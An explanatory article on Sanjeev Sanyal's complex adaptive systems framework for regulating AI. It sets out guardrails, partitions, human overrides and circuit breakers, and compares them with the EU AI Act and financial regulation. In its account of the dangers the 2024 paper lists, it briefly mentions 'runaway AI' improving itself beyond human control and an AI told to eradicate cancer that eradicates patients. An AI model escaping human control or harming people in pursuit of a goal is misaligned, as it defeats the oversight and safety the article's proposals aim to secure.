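# Sanjeev Sanyal's complex adaptive systems framework for regulating AI

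## Sanyal, complexity in economic policy, and the 2024 paper

Sanjeev Sanyal is an Indian economist who wants governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in much the way they regulate stock markets. Market regulators cannot predict next year's share prices, but they can limit how much traders borrow, make companies publish audited accounts, stop trading when prices fall too fast and hold directors liable for what their firms do. Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same approach to AI. They treat AI as a complex adaptive system, meaning one with many parts that adjust to one another, so that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts. If they are right, officials cannot know in advance which AI systems will be dangerous, and a law that depends on their knowing this is unsound.

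The European Union's AI Act is such a law. It sorts systems into risk classes before harm occurs (ex-ante risk classification) and sets duties for each class. Sanyal and his co-authors reject this sorting, but they do not want less regulation. They propose binding limits, compulsory audits and a new regulator to enforce them. They also criticise the United States for relying on voluntary promises from AI companies, as it largely did in 2023, and the United Kingdom for issuing principles without backing them by statute.

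Sanyal came to the subject from financial markets, where he began working in the 1990s. He was Deutsche Bank's chief economist for South and Southeast Asia until 2008, returned to the bank in 2011, and left at the end of 2015 as a managing director. In February 2017 he became Principal Economic Adviser in India's Finance Ministry. His term ended on 20 February 2022, and two days later he joined the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister (EAC-PM), a small advisory body with no regulatory power. He appears to still be a member. Business Today's *'True founder of Bengaluru's IT hub is Jyoti Basu'* (2026), published on 30 August, labels him a council member in a photograph. Business Today's *Sanjeev Sanyal warns* (2026), published six weeks later, calls him only an economist, so his current membership is slightly uncertain.

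### What a complex adaptive system is

A city is an everyday example of a complex adaptive system. No one runs a city as a whole. Families choose where to live based on rent, schools and the trip to work. Shops open where there are customers, and bus companies run routes where there are riders. Complexity theorists call these decision-makers agents. The system is adaptive because every agent keeps changing its behaviour in response to the others.

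Suppose a good restaurant opens on a quiet street. Its diners attract more restaurants, and the street gets a reputation for food. This is feedback, an effect that acts back on its own cause. It amplifies the change at first, then damps it later when landlords raise the rent and the cheaper places close. The resulting food district is an example of emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts shows alone. No restaurateur planned the district, and studying one kitchen closely would not have revealed that it was coming. If the first owner had signed a lease half a mile away, the district might have grown up there instead. This sensitivity to small changes is often called the butterfly effect.

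Large shocks can have small results, according to InsideIIM, a website for Indian business students, in its report of one of Sanyal's lectures. Popular accounts of the butterfly effect, in which small causes have large results, tend to leave out the reverse. A city may lose its biggest employer, for example, and recover within a few years. One therefore cannot infer the size of an effect from the size of its cause. On this view, such a system also tends not to settle at an equilibrium, the resting point that much of textbook economics assumes.

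None of this is true of a machine that is merely complicated. A jet engine has thousands of parts, but they do not change their behaviour when engineers adjust the controls to allow for them. When planners widen a road to relieve a traffic jam, however, some people who used to take the train start driving, and the road may fill up again. Regulators of any complex adaptive system have to deal with this kind of reaction.

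Policymakers can still do a good deal despite this kind of unpredictability. A city council can't know which building will catch fire next year, but it can require fireproof walls between all of them, which work wherever the fire starts. Much of the 2024 paper is an attempt to find equivalent safeguards for AI.

### From five-year plans to feedback

Sanyal held this view of the economy well before he wrote about AI. In *India in the Age of Ideas*, a collection of his essays from 2006 to 2018, Sanyal (2018) drew on the theory of complex adaptive systems, alongside ancient Indian texts and the Austrian school of economics, whose members distrust central planning.

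Sanyal argued against planning in a talk in New Delhi while he was at the Finance Ministry. He said socialist planners share with Keynesian, monetarist and neoclassical economists "the idea that the economy is some sort of gigantic machine", as quoted in BusinessWorld, an Indian business magazine. He saw evidence of this in their vocabulary, much of which comes from Newtonian mechanics and hydraulics. According to a write-up of the talk by Thinkers, he preferred to picture the economy as an ecosystem that responds almost organically to technological, geopolitical and domestic shocks.

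Sanyal used the example of a dog catching a Frisbee to show how anyone could make policy for such a system. The dog watches the disc, runs and corrects its course until it reaches it, without forecasting the landing point from wind speed and launch angle. According to BusinessWorld, he then applied the lesson to two cities. The architect Le Corbusier laid out Chandigarh to a master plan in the 1950s, while Singapore was Sanyal's example of a city that grows by feedback and adjustment. But Singapore's government owns most of the land and plans its use in detail. It also revises the plan every few years, so the lesson is much more about revising plans than about whether to plan at all.

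His example from Indian policy was the goods and services tax, which replaced a complicated set of central and state levies in 2017. BusinessWorld quoted him as saying that the tax was "very difficult to model" and likely to have all kinds of unintended consequences. The government did some modelling anyway, introduced the tax, and has changed its rates and procedures many times since. A sceptic could describe the same history as a rushed launch followed by years of repairs. Much of the burden of these changes fell on businesses, which had to relearn the rules.

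In January 2022, a few weeks before he left the ministry, Sanyal put the idea into the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2021-22* (2022), the government's annual report on the economy. He signed the preface and made policy under extreme uncertainty its theme, using two terms from software development. The "Waterfall" approach consists of "an upfront analysis of the issue, detailed planning and finally meticulous implementation", and his examples were five-year plans and rigid urban master plans. In the "Agile" approach, officials rely on feedback and "real-time monitoring of actual outcomes", change their response as results come in, and keep safety nets in place to cushion shocks. They still plan, but to compare scenarios and find out who is vulnerable rather than to predict what will happen.

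Technology, consumer behaviour, supply chains, geopolitics and the climate are each hard to forecast, Sanyal wrote, and the effects of their interactions are "fundamentally unpredictable". He preferred Agile policy for this reason, and would later give the same reason for his approach to AI. He said economists had responded to the unpredictability with ever more detailed plans, regulations and forecasting models, despite "more than adequate evidence that this did not improve outcomes". He did not cite that evidence in the preface, though he did cite Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-school economist whose Nobel Prize lecture was titled "The Pretence of Knowledge".

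Agile policy depends on up-to-date data. Sanyal thought it had become practical because officials could now follow tax receipts, digital payments, electricity production, cargo movements and satellite photographs almost in real time. Officials had very little data of that kind on AI in 2024. Some of the measures he and his co-authors later proposed, such as compulsory incident reports and a national registry of algorithms, would in effect create it.

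Feedback also has a weakness as a method, because a government that relies on it will make mistakes, and in a pandemic some mistakes are too harmful to risk. The first chapter of the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2021-22* described India's answer as a "Barbell Strategy". Investors use the term for a portfolio that combines very safe assets with a smaller amount of risky ones that may pay off well, and holds little in between. In the Survey's version, the safe end was a set of safety nets for vulnerable people and businesses, and a flexible response based on Bayesian updating replaced the risky end. Bayesian updating means starting from an estimate and revising it as new evidence arrives.

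In 2020 the government began with safety nets. It made food available to the poor, provided emergency liquidity to small and medium-sized firms and suspended the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code, so that a temporary loss of income would not push firms into bankruptcy. It then worked out packages for particular problems, one after another. The officials said that Agile policy "does not attempt to predict future outcomes", and gave this as the reason for having safety nets as well. In an interview with Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency, Sanyal said the most important thing to remember about March 2020 was "the sheer lack of information".

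This is a government's account of its own policy, and the officials did not test whether a detailed plan would have done worse. It is still a very useful guide to how Sanyal thinks, because his AI framework has the same structure. Fixed limits on AI systems and enforced separations between them guard against the worst case, whatever it turns out to be, and a regulator adjusts everything else as reports come in. This is a slightly surprising position for an admirer of Hayek, since people usually invoke his argument about the pretence of knowledge against regulators. Sanyal's framework is consistent with that argument if a regulator needs less foresight to set a fixed limit than to assign a risk class, but whether this is true for AI is one of the harder questions about the framework.

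### The article and the working paper

The AI argument first appeared in a newspaper article, Sanyal and Dudani's *How Best To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Hindustan Times, 7 November 2023). The article began with the dangers of "runaway AI" that improves itself beyond human control, failures that cascade through power grids and telecommunications, and surveillance good enough to predict and manipulate what people do. Sanyal and Dudani judged that the standard approaches to regulation, which start from impact analysis and risk assessment, "are unlikely to work". The subheading contained four of the 2024 paper's five themes: partitions, transparency, control points and accountability.

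President Biden had signed an executive order on AI eight days earlier, and EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act that December. The full paper followed in January 2024 as EAC-PM working paper number 26. Sanyal, a member of the council, wrote it with Chirag Dudani, an assistant consultant there, and Pranav Sharma, a consultant on science diplomacy at the Indian National Science Academy. None of them held a technical post, but they thank several computer scientists for their help, including Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, as well as the technology ethicist Joanna Bryson.

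The paper is 28 pages long, and the space is unevenly divided. A survey of policy in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, China and the United Nations fills twelve pages. The argument that AI is a complex adaptive system, on which the rest depends, takes up one. Sanyal and colleagues define such systems there by their "emergent collective behaviours" and give ant colonies, brains and cities as examples. The comparison with financial markets also gets a single page, near the end. In between come five pages on the principles themselves:

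1. **Guardrails and partitions.** Regulators should put fixed limits on what an AI system may do or where it may be used, and should keep systems apart so that a failure in one cannot spread to others.
2. **Manual overrides and authorisation chokepoints.** Humans should be able to halt or redirect an AI system while it runs, and a high-risk action should not go ahead until several qualified people have approved it.
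3. **Transparency and explainability.** Developers should open their core algorithms to outside auditors and document how they built each system, so that people can find out why it gave a particular output.
4. **Accountability.** The law should settle in advance who is liable when an AI system fails, and should require incident reports, so that those who build and run these systems have "skin in the game", meaning that they bear a loss if things go wrong.
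5. **A specialist regulator.** A dedicated expert body with a broad mandate should monitor AI systems, revise the rules as the technology changes and keep a national registry of algorithms.

The paper has the council's name on its cover, but its proposals were not council policy, and the council had no power to put them into force. The authors thank Bibek Debroy, the council's chairman at the time, but on the second page they take sole responsibility for the contents. A disclaimer adds that neither the EAC-PM nor the Government of India endorses the accuracy of the paper's facts, figures or opinions. The three authors hoped to provide what their conclusion calls "a new intellectual framework" for regulating the technology.

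## Why Sanyal rejects sorting AI by risk in advance

Sanyal's case against risk classes has four steps:

1. AI consists of many parts that interact and adapt to one another.
2. In a system of that kind, a small change can have a very large effect.
3. So nobody can forecast which AI systems will do harm.
4. So the risk classes that officials assign in advance will be wrong.

Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with face recognition. Developers sometimes use a separate program to design a neural network. It tries many candidate designs and keeps the ones that score best. In the paper's example, such a program chooses among billions of small adjustments to a face-recognition algorithm. If the search program "evolves in unexpected ways", the final system may be very different from the one its developers planned, and an official who had classified the planned system would not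 have classified the one that was built.

Most of the dangers they name are much larger than a faulty face-recognition system. They list engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons, as well as the runaway AI, failing power grids and mass surveillance mentioned in the newspaper article. They also fear that AI could fabricate "customized deceitful realities" to control how people behave. They point out that an AI would not need to be malevolent to do harm, since one instructed to eradicate cancer might eradicate the patients.

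This is a fairly detailed list of forecasts, although Sanyal and his co-authors think nobody can forecast harm. They could reply that one can name a danger without knowing which system will cause it or when, and they do propose setting guardrails now for "foreseeable risks". That reply is reasonable, but it also supports the EU's approach. The EU's lawmakers thought hiring programs needed more oversight than spam filters, without claiming to know which program would discriminate against whom.

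### Does AI adapt?

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The model can be hard to understand, but it doesn't adapt the way drivers adapt to a wider road. Testers can run it ten thousand times before release, and customers will get the same model. An ecosystem of models, firms and users does fit the definition of a complex adaptive system, because firms copy each other's products, users discover tricks that the developers never thought of, and developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

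Sanyal and colleagues apply the idea of a complex system sometimes to AI as a whole and sometimes to a single AI system, without saying when they switch. Within one page they compare algorithms to neurons and traders, describe the development of AI as an evolutionary process, and then discuss the parts of one face-recognition system. In their conclusion, they list the interacting components as "machine learning and neural networks", but a neural network is a kind of machine learning, not a separate component.

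The face-recognition example also concerns only development. Once the search program has finished, the developer has one model and can measure how often it misidentifies people. The example is a good argument against approving a system based on its blueprint, but a regulator who classifies systems by their use doesn't need the blueprint. Face recognition that the police use to pick people out of a crowd is risky whichever program designed it.

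Sanyal and his co-authors give a second, even weaker example, which they treat as a butterfly effect. MIT researchers found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, mainly because the training data contained too few of them. Such errors are predictable, since a system that has seen few examples of a group will usually do badly on that group, and developers can test for the problem before release.

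Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), two legal scholars and a mathematician, make the complexity argument more carefully in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They distinguish AI systems from the process of training them and from the environments in which people use them, and they add that complex behaviour varies a lot between types of AI. The journal *Patterns* published a peer-reviewed version as *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (2025).

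Sanyal's best evidence that AI is hard to forecast comes from models' new abilities. As developers add data, computing power and parameters, a model's average error in training falls along a smooth, predictable curve, but its abilities are much harder to predict. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples, though smaller models with a similar structure could not. OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had managed 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years. This evidence supports Sanyal's claim, but only for models that developers have not yet built. Once a model exists, developers can at least test it for the abilities they think to look for.

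Kolt and colleagues also find feedback loops in the world around the models. For example, algorithms that predict house prices can influence those prices, which then go into the next predictions. The evidence for cascades is thinner and comes largely from other networks, where, for instance, power cuts cause internet failures that cause more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues say only that similar dynamics could arise in AI, and perhaps already do. They are more definite about shared flaws. Many firms build products on the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT), so one defect can appear in all those products.

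So the premise is mostly true of the ecosystem and partly true of single models. Risk classes can still be useful, just as engineers who can't predict earthquakes know which regions need stronger buildings. Kolt and colleagues write that AI systems in closed environments "likely pose less severe risks" than highly connected ones. If so, officials can put a program that reads X-rays on one hospital computer in a lower class than an agent with access to the power grid, even if nobody can predict what either will do.

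Kolt and colleagues accept most of Sanyal's premises but still recommend risk thresholds that trigger regulation. They argue that when harm spreads from system to system, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burden of early precautions usually just adds up. They therefore want regulators to act on incomplete estimates of risk, for instance by requiring more safeguards when the first tests of a model reveal a dangerous ability. Sanyal responds to the same uncertainty by doing without the estimates. Their approach seems better, because a regulator with limited staff has to decide somehow which systems to look at first.

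### The complaint about Europe

The EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It bans AI that poses an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, which include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, are subject to strict rules. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, and the Act adds no new obligations for the rest.

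Sanyal and colleagues object that nobody agrees on what "high risk" means. They cite studies in which the risk level of many systems remained unclear, and the dispute between the European Parliament and the member states over biometric surveillance. They also argue that a low-risk system can become high-risk when its capabilities, users or setting change. Finally, they call the EU AI Act's reliance on "European values" arbitrary and impossible to define. The first two objections are serious, but the third is the weakest, since the Act refers to health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which courts have interpreted for years. Sanyal and colleagues make an exception for nuclear weapons, where they think the high risk is obvious, and they like the idea of a separate regulator.

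Sanyal and his co-authors also criticise the American, British and Chinese approaches. They fault the United States and the United Kingdom for a lack of enforcement. The main American step beyond voluntary promises was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Britain left its principles to existing regulators. China makes companies register their algorithms with the state, a system that Sanyal and his co-authors consider dangerously secretive, though they want a national registry too. As evidence against the Chinese model, they cite the "likely lab-leak origin" of Covid-19. That origin is still in dispute, and one of their three sources for it is a *Science* article about studies that pointed to an animal market.

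Sanyal put the argument more sharply on 20 February 2026, on a panel about AI in finance at the India AI Impact Summit (transcript in Digital Watch, *Secure Finance Risk-Based AI Policy for the Banking Sector*, 2026). Ajay Kumar Chaudhary, who gave the keynote, had just called for a "clear risk classification framework based on the systemic impact". Sanyal replied that one cannot put AI "into any real risk bucket", because it keeps evolving and "something totally innocuous might go and blow up the whole system". He predicted that Europe would either "strangulate the system by being too stringent" or relax the rules for the sake of progress and lose control.

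His example was social media. Twenty years earlier, he recalled, its promoters had said that people's views would converge once everybody could talk to everybody. Instead, the algorithms sorted people into echo chambers. Researchers disagree about how strong these echo chambers are, but the example still supports his argument, because few regulators in 2006 would have put Facebook in a high-risk class. The European Parliament tried to add social media platforms to the AI Act's high-risk list in 2023. The final Act left out their recommendation algorithms, and the EU relies instead on a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess their own risks.

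Sanyal's argument that sorting AI by risk in advance will either stifle it or lose control of it is less convincing. Officials can rate some systems too high and others too low, then correct the list. His own guardrails have the same problem, since someone has to set each fixed limit and may make it too tight or too loose.

Sanyal was slightly less critical of the United States than he had been in 2024. He said American companies are careful because a court may make them pay a billion dollars if something goes badly wrong, and that "in some ways it works better". But he added that the punishment comes only after the harm is done.

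### The AI Act in December 2026

Sanyal and colleagues were judging drafts of the EU's AI Act. The EU published the final Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The current law meets some of their objections.

The EU AI Act applies the high-risk label mainly to uses. Under Article 25, a firm that adapts an ordinary chatbot to screen job applicants takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. One of the main concerns in the paper was that a system can become riskier when its use changes, and under the Act such a system can change class without a new law.

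The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses under *Article 7*. It may add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, after weighing factors such as the harm it has already done and whether a human can override it. It may also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. However, it can only add uses within the eight areas that the Act already covers, such as education and employment. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, it must review the list every year, but has to report on the need for new areas only by August 2028 and every four years after that. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. Sanyal's objection is strongest here, because his main point is that harm may come from an area nobody was watching.

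General-purpose models were harder to fit into a law that regulates AI by use, because people use them for almost everything. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the member states added a chapter that regulates these models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Kolt and colleagues object that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which leaves out the unpredictable cascades that worry them most.

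The Act's rules for high-risk systems also include several measures similar to those Sanyal proposes. Providers must keep monitoring a system after its release and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, according to the law firm CMS. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can intervene and stop them. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature, two qualified people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This two-person check is very close to what Sanyal calls an authorisation chokepoint.

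Most of this is not yet in force. The main dates are:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
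| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay is that companies still lack the technical standards they would use to work out how to comply. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

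The 2026 amendments support Sanyal on a few points. The European Union concedes in them that its definition of a "safety component", which determines whether many systems count as high-risk, was too unclear for companies to apply and could have covered too many systems. It attributes the new ban to "technological and societal developments" since 2024. But fake pornographic images of real people were a familiar problem well before then, so lawmakers had been slow to act on a danger they could already see.

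High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Sanyal worries about systems that become dangerous because the world around them changes while their design stays the same, and this exemption could cover some of them.

Some European critics share his fear that regulation will stifle AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only postponed the problem. No company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so it is impossible to tell whether she and Sanyal are right.

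### Risk estimates in the paper and in markets

Sanyal and colleagues describe themselves as "agnostic to risk assessment" and consider their approach free of human bias because it needs no predictions, but some of their proposals depend on sorting AI by risk. In the section on accountability, they propose "categorizing sectors and apps by risk level". In the introduction, they recommend human oversight for "high-risk applications", and they also want several qualified people to approve any "high-risk action". Someone has to decide in advance which applications and actions are high-risk. Only the partitions are meant for every system, whatever its perceived risk.

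One possible defence is that actions are easier to classify than systems. Shutting down a power station is clearly a high-risk action, even to someone who knows nothing about the software involved. This distinction is sensible, but the EU can defend classifying uses in much the same way, so the disagreement becomes one about where to draw the lines.

The remaining point is Sanyal's comparison with stock markets, which governments manage without predicting them. He repeated it at the summit. Borrowing from other complex systems is reasonable. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar case, citing experience with ecosystems, economies and public health, though it says "the transfer is not perfect".

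Audits and disclosure rules fit the comparison, but other market rules depend heavily on estimates of risk. Sanyal and his co-authors list margin requirements among the rules they admire. A margin is a deposit that traders put up against possible losses, and in India its size depends partly on how much the share's price has been moving. SEBI, India's market regulator, also sorts shares into three groups by how easily they trade and requires larger margins for the riskier groups. Officials draw up this risk classification before any loss occurs, although it doesn't require anyone to predict next year's prices.

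Bank capital rules are an even clearer case. The international Basel standards require a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, to be at least 8% of its assets after weighting them by risk. In the standard method, a loan to a company has a weight of 100% if the company has no credit rating and 20% if it has a top rating. A bank therefore needs $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to an unrated company, but $1.6 million to lend the same amount to a top-rated one.

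These risk weights have failed badly, which supports Sanyal's argument. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by American mortgages, so banks held very little capital against them. Many of the securities then lost most of their value. Regulators responded by revising the weights and adding a cruder rule, the leverage ratio, which requires a bank's core capital to be at least 3% of its total exposure, however safe its assets look. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the risk classes and add a few limits that apply to every system, in case the classes are wrong.

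## Guardrails, partitions and human overrides

Sanyal proposes guardrails, partitions and human overrides as the counterpart to the leverage ratio. Sanyal and colleagues cover all three in less than two pages, much of it in bullet points, so a regulator would have to work out most of the details.

### Guardrails

Each AI system would have to stay within "clear, technically defined thresholds". Monitoring software would check it against these limits in real time and alert the regulator to any breach. Someone would also reassess the limits regularly as the system's performance and surroundings changed, although Sanyal and his co-authors do not say who. A few uses would be banned, but they name only one, decision-making about nuclear weapons.

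Guardrails work best when the dangerous quantity is easy to measure. If an AI system controls the gates of a dam, engineers can add a simple device that rejects any command to release more water than the river can carry. The device works whether the command results from a fault, a hack or bad data, so nobody has to predict the cause. A chatbot is much harder to constrain because its output is text, and no instrument measures how close a piece of medical advice is to being harmful.

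Even if the nuclear ban lets only a human order a launch, an AI system could still analyse the radar data that person relies on, and a false report of incoming missiles could lead to the same disaster.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed limits should not be the main tool for regulating AI. They start from a premise close to Sanyal's, that AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to predict how it will develop, and conclude that regulators cannot know where to put the guardrails. For example, a ban on using race as an input may not stop a program from discriminating, because the program can get much the same information from zip codes. The ban could even prevent developers from checking for discrimination.

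Coglianese and Crum would instead put companies on a "leash". Each company would have to write its own plan for finding and reducing the risks of its AI, follow it, record the results and revise the plan, while auditors checked the work. Similar rules have had some success elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators required safety plans from food producers. The main danger, which Coglianese and Crum acknowledge, is that companies will "go through the motions".

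Coglianese and Crum disagree with Sanyal less than the metaphors suggest. His thresholds are adjustable, and they would accept some fixed rules, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details to a user who asks about self-harm. A fixed ban seems better when officials can name something that no AI system should ever do, since a company's own plan might allow it. For most other things, a leash is more practical. But Coglianese and Crum would estimate the risks of AI tools to decide which ones need a leash and how strong it should be, and Sanyal wants to avoid making such estimates.

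Sanyal and colleagues also propose a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. They borrow the idea from financial technology, where India already uses it. Praveen Kamat, an official at GIFT City, India's international financial centre, described the method at the February 2026 summit (transcript in Digital Watch). The regulator caps possible losses without studying how the AI works, then writes rules based on what happens. Four Indian financial regulators share a sandbox for products that fall under more than one of them. Kamat said the main obstacle was legal, since companies may not trade in rupees in GIFT City but normally do so in the rest of India.

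A sandbox is good at catching faults that appear in small trials, but according to Sanyal's own theory, some of the worst behaviour appears only when many systems and people interact. A trial of Facebook with a thousand users would have revealed very little about its effects on politics.

### Partitions

Sanyal and colleagues model partitions on firebreaks, strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading, wherever it starts. They would put similar barriers around every AI system using containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with its own files and restricts what else on the computer it can reach. A virtual machine provides stronger separation by imitating a separate computer. Both are standard tools that contain many crashes and break-ins.

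Partitions do not stop AI systems from affecting each other through the outside world. Two trading programs in separate containers still respond to the same share prices, so when one sells and the price falls, the other may sell too. Much of the behaviour that Sanyal calls emergent arises this way. The paper's executive summary also calls for walls within deep learning models, which would be harder to build. A neural network spreads what it has learned across its weights, so there is often no obvious place to put a wall, and Sanyal and his co-authors suggest no method.

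Sanyal and his co-authors want to prohibit any "super-connected" AI system, including one that is "globally integrated", but do not define how much connection is too much. Connections are often the reason for using AI. A hospital may want the program that reads its X-rays to send the results to the program that schedules operations. If a partition separates them, someone has to copy the results by hand, and copying errors can harm patients too.

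At the summit Sanyal gave another reason for keeping AI in compartments. He said it was much better at bounded problems, such as chess, than at unbounded ones, such as planning someone's career, where it would "make up stuff" when it had no answer. He added that compartments would save energy, that India's start-ups could build bounded AI on modest budgets, and that an "AI of everything" would be a disaster. People can check the answer to a bounded problem more easily, and Sanyal advised them to do so. Bounded problems can still be dangerous, however. An error in balancing supply and demand on a power grid, for example, could black out a city.

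Sanyal and his co-authors thank Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, in their paper. A month after it appeared, Matthan wrote in *CAS Regulations for AI*, a column for Mint, that partitions would be "virtually impossible to implement" because developers build AI from shared modules and do most of their customising near the top. He conceded that engineers could still isolate core systems such as weapons and power grids, but thought they would have to build these systems from scratch and give up many of the benefits of existing work.

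Matthan is probably too pessimistic about core systems. A power company can download a model with public weights, instead of training its own, and run it on computers with no outside connection. It would get updates more slowly, which is a tolerable drawback. The larger problem is that its copy would have the same flaws as everyone else's.

### The outage of July 2024

Sanyal bases his main warning about connected systems on an ordinary software failure. On a podcast in July 2025, he recalled how an update a year earlier had brought airports and cash machines to a standstill, according to Business Today's *'SEBI for AI'* (2025). He said that the code was static, and that the failure of an AI system nobody fully understood would be worse. He therefore wanted firewalls between AI systems in different sectors, such as finance and infrastructure. He told the story again at the summit and blamed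 a "Microsoft program".

The update in fact came from CrowdStrike, a security company. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes the outage as "not a Microsoft incident". CrowdStrike's software on each computer expected 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024). The software then tried to read memory outside its allotted area, and Windows crashed. This happened on 8.5 million devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (2024).

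In the CrowdStrike outage, each computer received the same faulty file from the same supplier and crashed independently, so a firewall between banks and airports would have made no difference. A partition inside each computer would have been more useful, because CrowdStrike's software ran in the core of Windows, where one error can stop the whole machine.

The company had a guardrail, a program that checked updates before release, but a bug in the program let the faulty file through. The company also had a kind of override, since it could withdraw an update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then millions of computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of the affected software back online.

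The most useful remedy was to release updates in stages. CrowdStrike already did this for new versions of its software, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it had not staged rapid updates like the one that failed. It now sends these to a small group of computers first and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Staging is a partition in time, and Sanyal and colleagues could easily add it to their framework.

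The outage was a correlated failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that ten banks each run an AI system with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>-20</sup>. But if all ten run the same model, and there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it makes every copy fail, the chance that all ten fail is at least 0.5%, or one in 200, however well the banks are partitioned from each other. Each system might still have only a 1% chance of failing, so an inspector who checked one bank at a time would notice nothing unusual.

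Using a variety of models makes it less likely that all the banks fail together, but more likely that some of them do. If five of the banks switch to a second model with an independent 0.5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that flaws bring down all ten falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. But the chance that a flaw brings down at least five nearly doubles, to about 1%. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because developers train their models on similar data and may build in similar flaws.

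India's experience of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage supports the case for variety. The Reserve Bank of India found that only ten banks and other lenders had disruptions, all minor. It said this was because few banks used CrowdStrike and most kept their critical systems out of the cloud. This kind of protection may be weaker for AI. Chaudhary, the keynote speaker at the summit session, said that one firm controls over 90% of advanced chips and that a handful control foundation models. Sanyal's framework does not limit how many critical systems may depend on one model or supplier, and it should.

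### Overrides and chokepoints

Sanyal and colleagues want designers to identify where in an AI system's operation a human could most usefully step in, and to build in a way to halt or redirect the system there. For high-risk actions, they also propose authorisation chokepoints, where several qualified people must approve the action before it proceeds. Reviewers at every level would receive specialised training.

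Matthan objected that humans "can no longer keep up" with machines, and that companies had automated many decisions partly to avoid human bias. He is right about fast systems. Kamat recalled that while he was at SEBI in 2008, its surveillance staff noticed 1,000 share orders arriving within a couple of microseconds, too fast for any committee to approve them one by one. Shutting down a power station, by contrast, is rare and can usually wait a few minutes for a second signature. Chokepoints make sense for such actions, and Sanyal and his co-authors say they do not want to limit automation elsewhere.

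Coglianese and Crum offer training as the answer to the problem of human ability, but people also have to pay attention. They describe a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car hit a woman crossing the road at night. The car's AI detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The human driver who was there to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. An attentive driver might well have had time to brake. Training probably helps less with this problem, since people find it hard to keep watching a machine that almost never needs intervention.

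Adding reviewers does not always solve the problem either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of two reviewers wrongly approves one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in a hundred. But if both rely on the same misleading screen, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer will catch few of the dangerous actions the first one missed.

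### Circuit breakers as evidence

An automatic halt avoids the problem of slow or inattentive humans. Sanyal was already comparing manual overrides to the stock market's circuit breakers in November 2023, according to Business Standard's *Need Sebi-like regulatory model for artificial intelligence*. The comparison is slightly loose, because a circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. But it gives his framework a record of real use, which most proposals for AI lack.

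India has had market-wide circuit breakers since July 2001, under SEBI's *Index based market wide circuit breaker in compulsory rolling settlement* (2001). They halt trading in shares and share derivatives nationwide when a main index rises or falls by 10%, 15% or 20%. A 10% move before 1 pm now stops trading for 45 minutes, according to BSE's *Market Wide Circuit Breakers*.

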